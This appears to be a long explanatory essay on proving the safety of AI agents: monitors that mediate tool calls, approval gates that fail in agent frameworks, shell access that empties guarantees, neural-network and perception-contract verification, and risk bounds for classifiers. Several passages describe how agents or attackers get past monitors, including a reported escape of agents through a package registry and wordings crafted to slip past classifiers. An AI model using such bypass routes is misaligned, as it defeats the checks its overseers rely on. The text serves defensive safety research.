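Web requests are hard to describe correctly. Suppose a museum has moved its website and the old address redirects to the new one. Following the redirect means sending another request, which David and colleagues require the monitor to check separately. If the library's download software follows redirects automatically, the monitor may receive only the request to the old host. Host names cause a related problem because a name's owner can point it at a different machine. David and colleagues translate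 names into addresses in advance, keep the result for a stated period, and require the operator to check again if anything changes.

To enforce a rule about reading pages and posting data, the monitor must also inspect requests before encryption, for example in the tool that the agent calls. Web traffic is usually encrypted, so a monitor in the operating system's kernel can identify which machine a request goes to but not whether the request reads a page or posts data.

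Widely used software fails to meet the requirement that a refused action cannot happen. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) examines approval gates, cancellation and time limits in six popular open-source agent frameworks. The names and documentation of these controls imply that no effect they govern can happen while a run is paused, cancelled or out of time. The paper reports that this was true of none of the six. Five had a gate that asks for approval before an action, and in all five the gate paused its own branch of the run while an action in a neighbouring branch went ahead. In the library, a post could appear on the noticeboard while a librarian is still deciding whether to allow it.

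Nobody had proved those frameworks correct, so the finding does not contradict either theorem. But it shows that an operator cannot assume that a framework provides mediation just because it has a control called "approval".

Simultaneous actions make mediation harder in general. Both theorems assume that actions arrive one at a time, but *Harness Engineering* describes an agent, Mistral Vibe, that runs all the tool calls in one response at the same time. Hermes does so only if every call is a safe read or the calls work in separate folders. The library could put a queue in front of the monitor so the monitor finishes updating its record before it handles the next request. The queue would slow the agent down, and the queue's code would become part of the trusted base.

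### What the guarantee leaves out

A monitor can enforce only rules about what it observes. In the contract of David and colleagues, a network event records the destination, port, protocol, method and size of a request, but not its content or even which page the agent asked for. If two runs produce identical events but only one reveals a reader's question, the monitor must either allow the leak or block the harmless run as well.

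The guarantee also fails to block false statements, for the same reason. If the library's agent misreads a page and says a museum is open on Monday when it is closed, the agent has still taken only permitted actions.

Coarse labels can replace some judgements about meaning. AeonBox, Alcides Fonseca's design for an agent sandbox, marks a session as tainted once the agent has read a private code repository. A rule can then restrict tainted sessions without anyone interpreting the agent's messages. But the rule also stops harmless messages from those sessions. The monitor of David and colleagues could use such a label if whatever writes the event descriptions kept track of it.

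The five conditions also ignore the time of each event, so the pattern of delays between permitted requests can carry information. The budget is a total for the whole engagement, so the library's agent can send all ten requests in the same second, which might overload a small museum's website. David and colleagues suggest per-minute limits as an extension but have not proved anything about them.

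The guarantee also stops at the boundary of the verified software. The Python runtime, operating system or hardware beneath it may have faults. Moon and Varshney mention Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel that could give an ordinary user full control of the machine and went unnoticed for nearly a decade before its disclosure in April 2026. Moon and Varshney recommend running the verified software inside a sandbox, which may limit the damage if the boundary fails, though many sandboxes also depend on the operating system's kernel.

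Finally, neither theorem guarantees that the agent will get anything done. If the monitor blocked every request, the record would stay empty and satisfy the contract. The monitor never interferes with a sequence of events that satisfies the contract, because each event meets the five conditions when its turn comes, but the contract itself may forbid the agent's work.

The example contract of David and colleagues seems to have this problem. Their security-testing agent may send only requests that read data, and only to the client's own web addresses. It is also supposed to deliver its reports to the operator's dashboard. The disclosure condition permits this, but every event must meet all five conditions. The monitor would therefore block every report unless the dashboard is at one of the client's addresses and accepts reports through requests meant for reading. The theorem would still be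 true, and no proof of safety would have revealed the mistake, but a single trial run would have.

### Why a general-purpose command interface empties the guarantee

Many agents can run commands in a shell, the text interface that controls a computer. Suppose the library adds the action Run(command), in which the command can be any text. This adds only one form of action, but it can read files, contact websites and start other programs. The proof that Fetch contacts only listed museums remains valid, but it no longer limits which websites the agent contacts, because the agent can reach others through Run.

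A policy could try to inspect the command first, but it would have to predict the effects of arbitrary programs from their text. Moon and Varshney accept that with such an interface their guarantee "collapses" onto the command tool. The proof still correctly shows that the software passed on only commands, but that is worthless as a guarantee.

The coding agents trained in *SWE-MILE* (2026) have separate tools for searching, reading and editing files, but they can also do all three through a tool for running commands. To work out what an agent did, *SWE-MILE* analyses the text of its commands and compares fingerprints of the files from before and after they run. This is reasonable for assigning credit during training, where an occasional mistake only adds noise to the training signal. A safety guarantee would require every command to be classified correctly before it runs, and the fingerprints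 show a change only after it has happened.

Interfaces that start narrow tend to grow. *Separating Intelligence from Execution* (2026) describes a system in which agents write small workflows to run later. Its designers allow five kinds of step and leave out conditions, variables and text manipulation, because they have seen similar formats turn into accidental programming languages. However, one of the five kinds of step can call any tool connected to the system. If one of those tools runs commands, the limit on the workflow language does not limit what the agent can do.

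An operator who needs a shell can keep the boundary by moving it to the edge of a sandbox. The agent runs commands freely inside the sandbox, and the monitor checks each attempt to affect anything outside. David and colleagues require this kind of confinement for any tools that an agent acquires while running. The guarantee then covers lower-level events, such as connections to particular machines. The monitor can still keep the library's agent away from unlisted websites, but it cannot distinguish reading from posting once the request is encrypted.

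### Whether the guarantee weakens as AI becomes more capable

According to the announcement of a seminar on Moon and Varshney's work, their proof applies whether the AI is narrow, superintelligent, aligned or adversarial. This is true because the proof covers every sequence of actions, including those that only a more capable AI model than today's would think of. A proof about an AI model's learned behaviour would not automatically apply to a new model, which may behave differently.

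In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark wants a stronger guarantee, a proof that harm is impossible according to the laws of physics, which no AI can violate however intelligent it is. A theorem about an agent framework doesn't prove this, because it assumes that programmers have closed every other route to the outside world. An AI can use a route they missed without violating any law of physics.

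One objection is that a more capable AI is better at finding routes around the verified software. Complete mediation is the claim that no effect avoids that software. People usually support this claim by searching for such an effect and finding none, which is weak evidence if the AI can search more thoroughly than they did.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, state the disputed assumption unusually clearly. They treat the AI model as a superhuman adversary that knows every action, every safety rule and the logic that checks them, but they assume that it cannot bypass the monitor or alter the checker. In their tests on financial transfers and data leaks, no attack succeeded, and the core logical check took an average of 0.44 milliseconds. These are good results for the checking logic, but they give little support to the assumption about bypasses, where a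 superhuman adversary would matter most.

Moon and Varshney reply that the match between the formal description and the running software is a property of deterministic code and does not get worse when the AI improves. They are right that a better AI model does not by itself create a gap in existing code. But the chance of an accident depends on both whether a gap exists and whether the AI finds it.

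Suppose there is still a 5% chance, after careful inspection, that a bypass exists. If a weak agent would find an existing bypass in 1 case out of 100, the chance that the guarantee fails is 0.05%. If a stronger agent would find it in 90 cases out of 100, the chance is 4.5%, ninety times as high with the same software. The theorem is still valuable because the chance of failure through a bypass cannot exceed 5%, however capable the agent becomes. Better engineering can lower that limit, and a narrow interface helps because it leaves fewer routes to inspect.

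The ceiling holds only if the surrounding system stays the same. Operators tend to give more capable agents more tools, and agents now write some of the software around them. Both can introduce new bypasses. But defenders can also use capable AI models to look for gaps before deployment, much as AI-assisted searches for errors in Lean's kernel helped its developers.

The breach of July 2026 supports the objection more than the claim. The package registry could already send its own requests before OpenAI's agents used it to escape. The gap therefore existed regardless of how capable the agents were, although finding it depended on their capability. An operator who replaces an agent with a more capable one can keep the proof, but should repeat the search for bypasses with at least as much skill as the new agent has.

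## Proofs that rely on a learned component

A monitor can stop the library's agent from contacting an unlisted website without any information about museums, because the rules always forbid that action. But turning a car two degrees to the left keeps it in its lane on one road and takes it into oncoming traffic on another. A list of permitted steering commands can't distinguish these cases, so a safety proof has to use the car's position. If a neural network estimates the position from a camera image, the proof depends on the estimate being roughly right.

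A proof that assumes a network's answers are correct treats the network as an oracle. This is the opposite of an arbitrary-answer oracle, for which the proof must hold whatever the answers are. A proof can treat a classifier that decides whether an email contains customer data, or a person who decides whether to approve a payment, in the same way. Researchers support the premise that such a component is right either by proving facts about it or by measuring its errors.

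### Local robustness

A neural network that classifies pictures gives each possible label a score and chooses the label with the highest one. The property that researchers most often try to prove is local robustness, which means that small changes to a particular input leave its label unchanged. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give a formula equivalent to the following, where x* is the original input, y is its label and fᵢ(x) is the score of label i:

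- for every x with ‖x − x*‖ ≤ ε, and every label i: f_y(x) ≥ fᵢ(x)

The number ε limits the size of the change. For a picture, it is usually the most that any one pixel value may change. The formula does not require y to be the correct label, so a network that labels every picture "cat" counts as robust for any ε.

Suppose a tiny network reads the brightness x of a patch of road and decides whether the patch contains a white line. It has two neurons, h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, x − 2). The score for "line" minus the score for "no line" is

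margin = h₁ − 1.5h₂,

and the network answers "line" when the margin is positive. At x* = 2, the margin is 2.

To prove robustness for ε = 0.5, a verifier has to cover every brightness from 1.5 to 2.5. Interval bound propagation does this by replacing each number with a range that must contain it. In this case, h₁ lies between 1.5 and 2.5, and h₂ lies between 0 and 0.5. The margin is therefore at least 1.5 − 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Because this bound is positive, the short calculation proves robustness for all of the infinitely many brightnesses in the range.

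The method fails for ε = 1. The brightness now runs from 1 to 3, so h₁ lies between 1 and 3 and h₂ between 0 and 1. The lower bound on the margin is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the verifier can't rule out a change in the answer. But the true margin rises from 1 to 2 as x goes from 1 to 2, then falls to 1.5 at x = 3, so it never drops below 1. The verifier raises a false alarm because it combines the lowest h₁, which occurs only at x = 1, with the highest h₂, which occurs only at x = 3.

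Splitting the range at x = 2 solves the problem because the lower bound on the margin is then positive in both halves. In the lower half, h₂ is 0 and h₁ is at least 1, so the margin is at least 1. In the upper half, h₁ is at least 2 and h₂ is at most 1, so the margin is at least 0.5. A verifier can also keep a formula for each neuron instead of a range. In the upper half, h₂ equals x − 2, so the margin equals 3 − 0.5x, and its exact minimum is 1.5.

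Some alarms are correct. For ε = 5, the brightness can reach 7, where the margin is 7 − 7.5 = −0.5. Anyone can confirm this counterexample by running the network on it.

Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues describe a trade-off between scalability and precision in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*. Methods based on loose bounds scale to larger networks and never miss a violation, but they raise false alarms. Methods that settle every case avoid false alarms but scale badly, because each neuron that might be on or off can double the number of cases. Fifty such neurons could require about 10¹⁵ cases.

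### How large a network the tools can verify

Researchers compare their tools every year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results, which the organisers presented in July 2026. The main track had 24 sets of problems, up from 16 the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit.

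The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. Like the two-neuron example, it combines formulas for the neurons with splitting, but it runs on graphics processors. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

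The 94% success rate applies to the competition's problems, not to the networks people use in general. The entrants voted on which problem sets to include, and nearly a third of the problems came from one set of sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, and the largest accounted for only 18 problems. Large language models can have hundreds of billions of parameters, more than a thousand times as many as the largest network in the competition.

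Making even a small network robust can lower its accuracy. One set of problems used networks trained to be easy to certify. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, one such network labelled 83.5% of the test pictures correctly. With up to 1,000 seconds per picture, α,β-CROWN proved that the network labelled 66.0% correctly and would still do so if each colour value changed by up to 2 steps out of 255. It ran out of time on 6.6%. A similar network trained for changes of up to 8 steps labelled only 57.2% correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that 35.5% would stay correct under changes of that size.

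The sentence classifiers show how narrow a proved property can be. One is meant to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A separate language model first converts each sentence into 30 numbers. The researchers generated rewordings of a sentence, converted them too, and drew the smallest box containing all the results. A proof covers every point in that box, but not rewordings that fall outside it. It also relies on the language model's conversion, which is unverified.

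Verifiers also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues counted one incorrect result or missing counterexample from α,β-CROWN, 94 from NeuralSAT and 955 from Agate. Agate's developer blamed a late bug in the code that outputs counterexamples. These counts may be too low, because the competition organisers can penalise a false claim that a property holds only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. They have added problems with known answers or deliberately hidden counterexamples, and eventually want every tool to supply a checkable certificate with its proofs.

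### When the deployed network uses different arithmetic

The organisers have had particular trouble with counterexamples that depend on rounding. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits slightly, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. Since 2026, the input must meet the limits exactly, and the organisers run the network on it in a fixed software environment. If the output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result cannot overturn another tool's proof.

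Computers round numbers because they store only a limited number of digits for each one. Single precision, a common format, keeps 24 binary digits. The number 2²⁴ + 1 needs 25, so the computer rounds it to 2²⁴. As Szász and colleagues point out, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ therefore gives 0 in single precision but 1 in double precision, which keeps more digits. The order of the terms also matters, because 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in both formats.

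Most verifiers prove facts about an ideal network that computes with exact real numbers, but the deployed network can behave very differently. Szász and colleagues demonstrated this by altering a classifier of handwritten digits so that its behaviour depended on how the arithmetic was done. One version labelled 98.11% of the test digits correctly in one numerical precision and 0.11% in another. A second version scored 0.11% when a graphics processor handled the digits one at a time and 98.11% when it handled them in batches of ten, because the batch size changed the order in which numbers were added.

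The researchers then tried eight well-known verifiers in ten configurations. None detected the harmful behaviour that depended on precision. All caught the easiest version that depended on the order of sums, but none caught the hardest, although that version did not misbehave in any of the environments they tested. More precise arithmetic in the verifier would not help, since it would only describe the ideal network more accurately.

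These attacks require someone, such as a dishonest supplier, to tamper with the network before verification. In an ordinary network, rounding usually changes the scores very little, so a proof with a comfortable margin should still hold. The proved margin of 0.5 in the two-neuron example is millions of times larger than a rounding error in single precision. But any margin, however small, satisfies the robustness formula, and Szász and colleagues cite work in which reordering the operations alone changed a label.

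They suggest that a verifier follow the deployed computation exactly, with the same precision, rounding and order of operations. This works only if the deployment always computes in the same way, and it adds the software libraries and hardware to the proof's premises. An update to a graphics library could then invalidate the proof without changing any parameters. Another possibility is fixed-point arithmetic, in which the rounding error has a known limit.

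Other researchers are working on the same gap. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) address the arithmetic that computers actually use. *TAO* (2025) accepts any result within a tolerance set for each operation, because forcing every machine to produce identical results slows computation and takes engineering effort. *TorchLean* (2026), which formalises neural networks in Lean, points out that a trained network may exist as a Python object, an exported file and a compiled program. A proof about one of these does not automatically apply to the others.

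### Perception contracts

Robustness is often the wrong property to prove for a system that uses a camera. A pilot wants the network to find the runway, but nobody can write a formula for which arrays of pixels show a runway. Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign avoids this problem by starting from the safety of the whole system and working out how accurate the network has to be.

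Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) compares the method to driving with a poor speedometer. If the speedometer is never wrong by more than 5 miles per hour, a driver can avoid speeding by keeping the reading at least 5 below the limit, without knowing why the speedometer is wrong.

The group calls its version of this error limit a perception contract. It is an example of an assume-guarantee contract, a statement that a component behaves in a given way provided its surroundings meet stated conditions. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define it by a band M(x), the set of estimates that the network may return when the true state is x. The contract has two conditions:

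- Conformance: in every state and environment covered, the network's estimate lies in M(x).
- Correctness: the system stays safe if the controller receives any estimate in M(x).

If both hold, the system is safe. The correctness proof assumes only that the network meets the conformance condition. It treats the network as an oracle that may return any answer inside the band, so it does not need to describe the network's millions of parameters.

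When the warehouse cart was moving at 8 metres per second, the monitor let the AI controller accelerate only if the wall was at least 14.4 metres away. Suppose a network now estimates that distance from camera images, always to within 10% of the truth. The monitor must then require an estimate of at least 15.9 metres, because the true distance could be as low as 15.9/1.1 ≈ 14.5. With a 30% error band, it must require about 18.7 metres. A wider band is easier for the network to meet, but it makes the monitor block acceleration farther from the wall. If the band is too wide, the cart may never be able to move.

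### Lane keeping, landing and bad weather

Mitra's group first applied perception contracts to a car that uses a camera to stay in its lane. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) explains that the group built the band from data and used program analysis to prove that the controller would keep the car in its lane. They could only test whether perception stayed within the band, because that depends on how a neural network responds to light and weather.

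Li and colleagues extended the method to a simulated aircraft landing that starts 2.3 kilometres from the runway. A neural network finds key points on the runway in the camera image, and a geometric calculation turns them into an estimate of the aircraft's position and direction. To be safe, the aircraft must stay inside a series of boxes that shrink towards the touchdown point.

The algorithm starts with a range of lighting conditions and samples the network's errors to construct a band. It then computes a region containing every position the aircraft could reach if all the estimates stayed within the band. If this region extends outside the boxes, the algorithm removes the lighting conditions with the largest errors, splits the set of starting positions into smaller parts, and tries again. After 12 rounds, it found a set of lighting conditions for which the region stayed inside the boxes.

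The excluded conditions included some scenes with nearly normal background light, where the network did badly because glare from the sun hid the runway markings. In some darker scenes, the same sun angle provided enough light for the network to work well. The aircraft stayed inside the boxes in all 30 simulated landings under the accepted conditions, but left them in 8 out of 10 under the excluded conditions.

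However, the theorem requires every estimate to lie in the band, and only 92.4% of about 40,000 sampled estimates did. Li and colleagues use a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, to relate this figure to the true rate. If the samples are independent and the band is fixed in advance, the true rate is at least

p̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

with confidence 1 − δ, where p̂ is the measured rate and n is the number of samples. For δ = 0.001 and n = 40,000, the second term is about 0.9 percentage points, so the true rate would be at least 91.5%. Strictly, the inequality doesn't apply here, because the algorithm fitted the band to the same samples. A fresh set of samples would avoid this problem.

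The simulated landings provide a separate check. About 98.6% of the roughly 30,000 estimates lay in the band. The other 410 averaged 14 per landing, and a single estimate outside the band makes the theorem inapplicable. One aircraft left the computed region but stayed inside the boxes. The landings were safe partly because the controller could tolerate a few bad estimates, and the theorem does not cover that tolerance.

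Li and colleagues also studied a simulated drone flying through gates. They aimed for only 70% conformance because the drone's perception was very sensitive to fog and darkness. The drone completed all 20 flights safely in the accepted conditions and failed 19 of 20 flights in other conditions. This suggests the method is good at finding dangerous conditions even when its premise is far from true.

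In February 2024, Nautilus reported that the aerospace company Sierra Nevada was testing the method as a way to land a drone on an aircraft carrier, and that Boeing planned to try it on an experimental aircraft that year.

A moving vehicle has an estimate of its state but not the true state, so a monitor has to use the contract in reverse, to find the set of true states consistent with the estimate. If the cart's camera reports 15.9 metres with a 10% error band, the true distance is between 14.5 and 17.7 metres, and the cart should act as if it were 14.5. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, learned such a set from data and used it to land a quadcopter safely. The same quadcopter failed to land safely when its controller ignored the possible error.

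Miao and colleagues tested this idea on a simulated car that follows another vehicle and stays in its lane. Their 54 scenarios combine three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. The car was safe in all 54 when it had perfect information. When neural networks estimated its position and the distance to the vehicle ahead, it was safe in the nine clear-weather scenarios but unsafe in the other 45, for which the researchers had deliberately chosen severe weather.

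They then trained another network to infer a set of possible true states from each observation, and had the controller respond to the most dangerous one. This made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe and increased the average journey time by only 2.8%. In each of the remaining 12, the true state was outside the inferred set at some point. These failures do not contradict the theorem, which guarantees safety if the set always contains the true state. On separate test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

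The theorem has another doubtful premise, that a command which is safe in a more dangerous state is also safe in a less dangerous one. This is reasonable for braking but can fail for steering. A car at the left edge of its lane needs to steer right, and the same command could take a car near the right edge out of the lane.

### How doubt about the premises reaches the conclusion

A valid proof shows that no violation can occur if all its premises hold. If a violation does occur, at least one premise must have failed. For premises A₁ to A_k, this gives

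P(violation) ≤ P(A₁ fails) + … + P(A_k fails).

Suppose the company with the email agent has a proof that no customer data leaves the company over the next month. The proof has three premises. The developers estimate a 2% chance that the definition of customer data omits something important, a 1% chance that the agent can send a message around the monitor, and a 3% chance that the classifier misses some customer data. The chance of a leak is then at most 6%.

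The sum is valid even if the failures are not independent. If two premises fail together, the sum counts that case twice, which can only overstate the risk. It can also overstate the risk when a premise fails without causing harm, as happened in the simulated landings. But a missing premise makes the sum too low. If the developers forgot that the agent can also write to a shared calendar, the true risk could exceed 6%.

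If the developers prove that no message can avoid the monitor, and the proof adds no new doubtful premises, the bound falls from 6% to 5%. To get it below 5%, they have to improve the definition or the classifier.

The first two estimates are mostly matters of judgement, but tests can provide better evidence about the classifier. Suppose it makes no mistakes in 3,000 independent tests that resemble its real work. If its true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This equals 5% when p is about 0.1%, so with 95% confidence the error rate is at most 0.1% per decision. One mistake in 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16%. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) uses the general version of this calculation, the Clopper–Pearson bound, to turn test results into limits on a tool's failure rate.

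An error rate of 0.1% sounds low, but the agent may depend on the classifier many times:

| Decisions | Bound on the chance of any error | Bound if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% |

Without assuming that errors are independent, the bound on the chance of at least one mistake in 1,000 decisions is 100%, which guarantees nothing. Even if the errors are independent, the tests cannot rule out a 63% chance. To lower the bound to 1% without assuming independence, the developers would need an error rate of one in 100,000, supported by about 300,000 tests without a mistake.

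The bound also stops applying when conditions change. In the experiments by Miao and colleagues, the same networks were good enough in all nine clear-weather scenarios but in none of the other 45. Three thousand successful tests in clear weather would not have revealed this. Similarly, tests on a company's English emails don't measure how well the classifier reads Portuguese ones.

An attacker who can influence what the agent writes can search for wordings that the classifier misses. Once the attacker finds one that works reliably, the classifier's error rate on the attacker's emails is close to 100%.

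### Classifiers and human judges

The company could ask an employee to approve each message the classifier clears. The proof would then also rely on a human oracle. As with a second proof checker, this helps less if the employee and the classifier make the same mistakes. For example, both might overlook messages that describe a customer without naming them. In the worst case, the employee catches none of the leaks that the classifier misses.

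The employee's error rate can also change. Someone who checks ten messages carefully in a test may pay less attention to the two hundredth message of the day, especially if the classifier has cleared all the earlier ones. Solko-Breslin and colleagues warn of this approval fatigue when a monitor hands difficult cases to a person. A premise about human judgement should therefore specify the workload and what the person sees before deciding.

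### Bounding an agent's risk without assuming independence

Solko-Breslin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, developed a monitor that accounts for these uncertainties. Before each action, it computes an upper bound on the chance that the action breaks a rule, and blocks the action if the bound is too high. The calculation requires no assumption about how the errors of the classifiers and tools involved are related.

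In the main example, an agent removes sensitive information from file A, combines the result with file B, and sends the combined file to another company. A classifier gives file A a 90% chance of being sensitive and file B a 20% chance. The tool that removes sensitive information fails 10% of the time. The combined file is sensitive if B is sensitive, or if A is sensitive and the tool fails.

If these events are independent, the chance that A is sensitive and the tool fails is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The chance of a leak through either A or B is then 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272. But the tool might fail only on sensitive files, which would raise the chance of a leak through A from 0.09 to 0.1. Those failures might also occur only when B is not sensitive, so that the two routes to a leak never overlap. The chance of a leak would then be 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.300, the highest value consistent with the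 three given probabilities.

The difference is small here, but it matters if the company blocks every action with a risk of 30% or more. The difference can also be much larger. An agent might run the same removal tool twice on the same file. If the failures were independent, a 10% failure rate would fall to 1%. But a tool that misses a name on the first pass will probably miss it again on the second, so the true rate may still be 10%.

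Ordinary monitors often lose this information earlier by turning each probability into a yes or no. In another example, a classifier gives one message a 45% chance of containing secret information and a second message a 25% chance. A monitor that ignores anything below 50% treats both as harmless, so it lets the agent send text based on both to an outside service. The chance that at least one message contains secret information is 59% if the two are independent, and could be as high as 70% if they are not.

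Finding the exact worst case means considering every combination of true and false facts, and the number of combinations doubles with each new fact. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore track only the probability of each fact and the probability that each pair of facts is true together. These looser conditions also allow some sets of numbers that no real combination of events could produce, so the highest risk they allow is at least as high as the true worst case. The monitor may block too much, but it never underestimates the risk implied by the probabilities it receives.

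They tested the method on 197 sequences of shell commands from the Intercode benchmark and 377 sequences of agent actions from ATBench, leaving out those too complicated for an exact answer. They measured security as the share of excessively risky actions that a monitor blocked, and utility as the share of blocked actions that really were too risky. The results for Intercode were as follows:

| Risk limit | New method: security | New method: utility | Independence assumed: security | Same, using upper limits: security |
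|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 60.0% | 95.8% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 70.2% | 83.0% |
| 80% | 100% | 100% | 63.6% | 93.9% |

The last two columns suggest that the competing method missed actions in the first comparison mainly because it drew a random value from each input range, such as a failure rate between 5% and 15%. When it used the upper limit instead, it caught most of the actions it had previously missed. Assuming independence still caused it to miss between 4% and 17% of them.

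On ATBench, the new method again blocked every action that was too risky, and its utility was at least 98.3%. It took an average of 0.2 seconds on Intercode and 0.3 seconds on ATBench, compared with 1.0 and 7.2 seconds for Praline, an earlier method that also allows for related errors. On a third set of problems, which had more complicated dependencies, the new method was slower, taking 1.9 seconds compared with Praline's 0.3.

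Assuming independence can also make a monitor too strict. If sensitive files tend to occur together, the chance that at least one is sensitive is lower than independence implies. When the researchers specified that all the input files were related in this way, only 61% of the actions that the competing method blocked at the 20% limit were really too risky. For the new method, which could use this information, the figure was 98%.

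The calculation performed well in these tests, but the tests do not measure how many real leaks the monitor would prevent. Solko-Breslin and colleagues generated the classifiers' probability ranges at random and judged each method against the exact worst case for those ranges. A score of 100% security therefore means that the approximation never fell on the wrong side of the limit. If a real classifier's failure rate is higher than the stated range, the computed bound can be too low.

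The bound also approaches 100% as an agent uses more files and tools, for the same reason that the guarantee from 3,000 tests became uninformative over 1,000 decisions. The monitor must then block nearly everything, ask a person, or use further evidence about how the errors are related. It also needs a description of what each tool does to sensitive data, which is easy to write for a command that copies a file but much harder for a script the agent has just written.

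The premise most likely to fail under attack is that an attacker cannot affect the failure rates of the classifiers and tools. Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume this and suggest two ways to justify it. The classifier could receive only data from trusted sources, which rules out much of what an agent reads on the web, or it could be robust to every change the attacker can make. Neural network verification can sometimes prove such robustness for a small classifier and a precisely defined set of changes, but an attacker who writes an email can change far more than a few input values within fixed bounds.

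## What no verifier can decide

No single procedure can correctly sort every program into safe and unsafe. Developers can often strengthen a doubtful premise, for example by testing a classifier on more emails, but no amount of testing or engineering can remove this limit, which is a theorem of computability theory. They can still prove particular programs safe. For example, the program that forwards at most ten web requests has a proof a few lines long. Some writers conclude from the theorem that verifying AI agents is hopeless, usually because they confuse it with the false claim that nobody can prove any particular program safe. Kang and Kim compare the mistake to thinking that nobody can prove any theorem because no procedure recognises all of them.

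### From the halting problem to safety

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program ever stops. Turing proved in 1936, in a slightly different form, that no procedure gives the right answer in every case. Suppose a procedure D did. Someone could then write a program G that takes another program's code as input and uses D to find out whether that program stops when it runs on its own code. If D's answer is "stops", G runs forever, and if the answer is "runs forever", G stops. When G runs on its own code, D's answer about G is wrong either way, so D cannot exist.

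The same limit applies to safety. Take the rule that a program must never send an eleventh web request, and suppose a procedure S could tell for every program whether it obeys the rule. Then S would solve the halting problem:

1. Choose any program e.
2. Write a new program Pₑ that simulates e without sending any requests. If the simulation stops, Pₑ sends eleven requests.
3. If e stops, Pₑ breaks the rule. If e runs forever, Pₑ never gets past the simulation, so it is safe.
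4. Apply S to Pₑ. The answer "unsafe" means that e stops, and "safe" means that it does not.

Since no program can solve the halting problem, S cannot exist either. Kang and Kim state the two assumptions behind this argument: at least one program can break the rule, and running a harmless simulation first neither breaks the rule nor prevents a later violation. The second assumption fails if the computer shuts every program down after an hour.

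*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) applies a similar construction to AI agents. An AI model does a limited amount of computation each time it chooses an action. But an agent can start a program, wait for it to finish and then do something dangerous, so the agent is unsafe if and only if the program stops. The difficulty comes from the agent's tools and would remain even if researchers understood the model perfectly.

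A developer can still build a safe system around Pₑ. If all of Pₑ's requests go through the ten-request program, the system never sends an eleventh, whether or not e stops.

### Why a better AI proposer does not help

Anyone can confirm that a run is unsafe by checking a finite record, like the one that ends with the eleventh request. A record without a violation doesn't show that the program is safe, because a violation may still occur later in the run.

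A finite proof can show that a particular program is safe, but no system of machine-checkable evidence covers all safe programs and no unsafe ones. If one did, a computer could alternate between searching for a violation and searching for evidence of safety. One search would always succeed, so the computer could decide whether any given program is safe, which no algorithm can do.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives an example of a program whose safety depends on an open problem. The program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes, so it is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Tests of up to a million steps found no violation, but this is almost no evidence about the conjecture. Until the 1990s, the safety of a similar program that searched for a counterexample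 to Fermat's Last Theorem also depended on an open problem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's proof showed that such a program is safe, so a program that nobody can verify now may later be proved safe.

Kang and Kim prove that AI models cannot get around the theorem, even though they have become very good at finding exploits and proofs. Suppose an AI model proposes possible attacks on a program, a mechanical check tests each one, and the search gives up after a set number of attempts. Any violation this search reports is real, but the search must fail to find violations in infinitely many unsafe programs. If it failed on only finitely many, someone could list them in a table and use it to correct the search's answers. The corrected search would then correctly classify every program as safe or unsafe, which is impossible.

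The argument assumes only that the proposer is a program that always produces its next suggestion, so it applies to every AI model, however well trained. Without a limit on attempts, the search never gives a wrong answer, but it runs forever on every safe program. Randomness does not help either, because, as Pérez-Acle notes, a randomised checker that is right about every program with probability at least 2/3 could be turned into a deterministic one that is always right.

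A better proposer makes the search faster. In an experiment by Lu, a search procedure repaired small logic programs to match 2,187 different targets. Trying candidates in order took 1,094 checks on average, while using the counterexamples from failed attempts took about 10. Both methods could reach the same targets. Similarly, a better AI model cannot find a safety proof that does not exist, but a developer who needs to verify one system may care a great deal whether finding its proof takes a day or ten years.

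### Idealised oracles

Turing's imaginary oracles can be used to compare how hard undecidable questions are. Suppose a verifier had an oracle that correctly answered every halting question about ordinary programs. The verifier could then decide whether a given ordinary program is safe. It would describe a second program that searches all of the first program's runs and stops at the first violation, then ask the oracle whether the second program ever stops.

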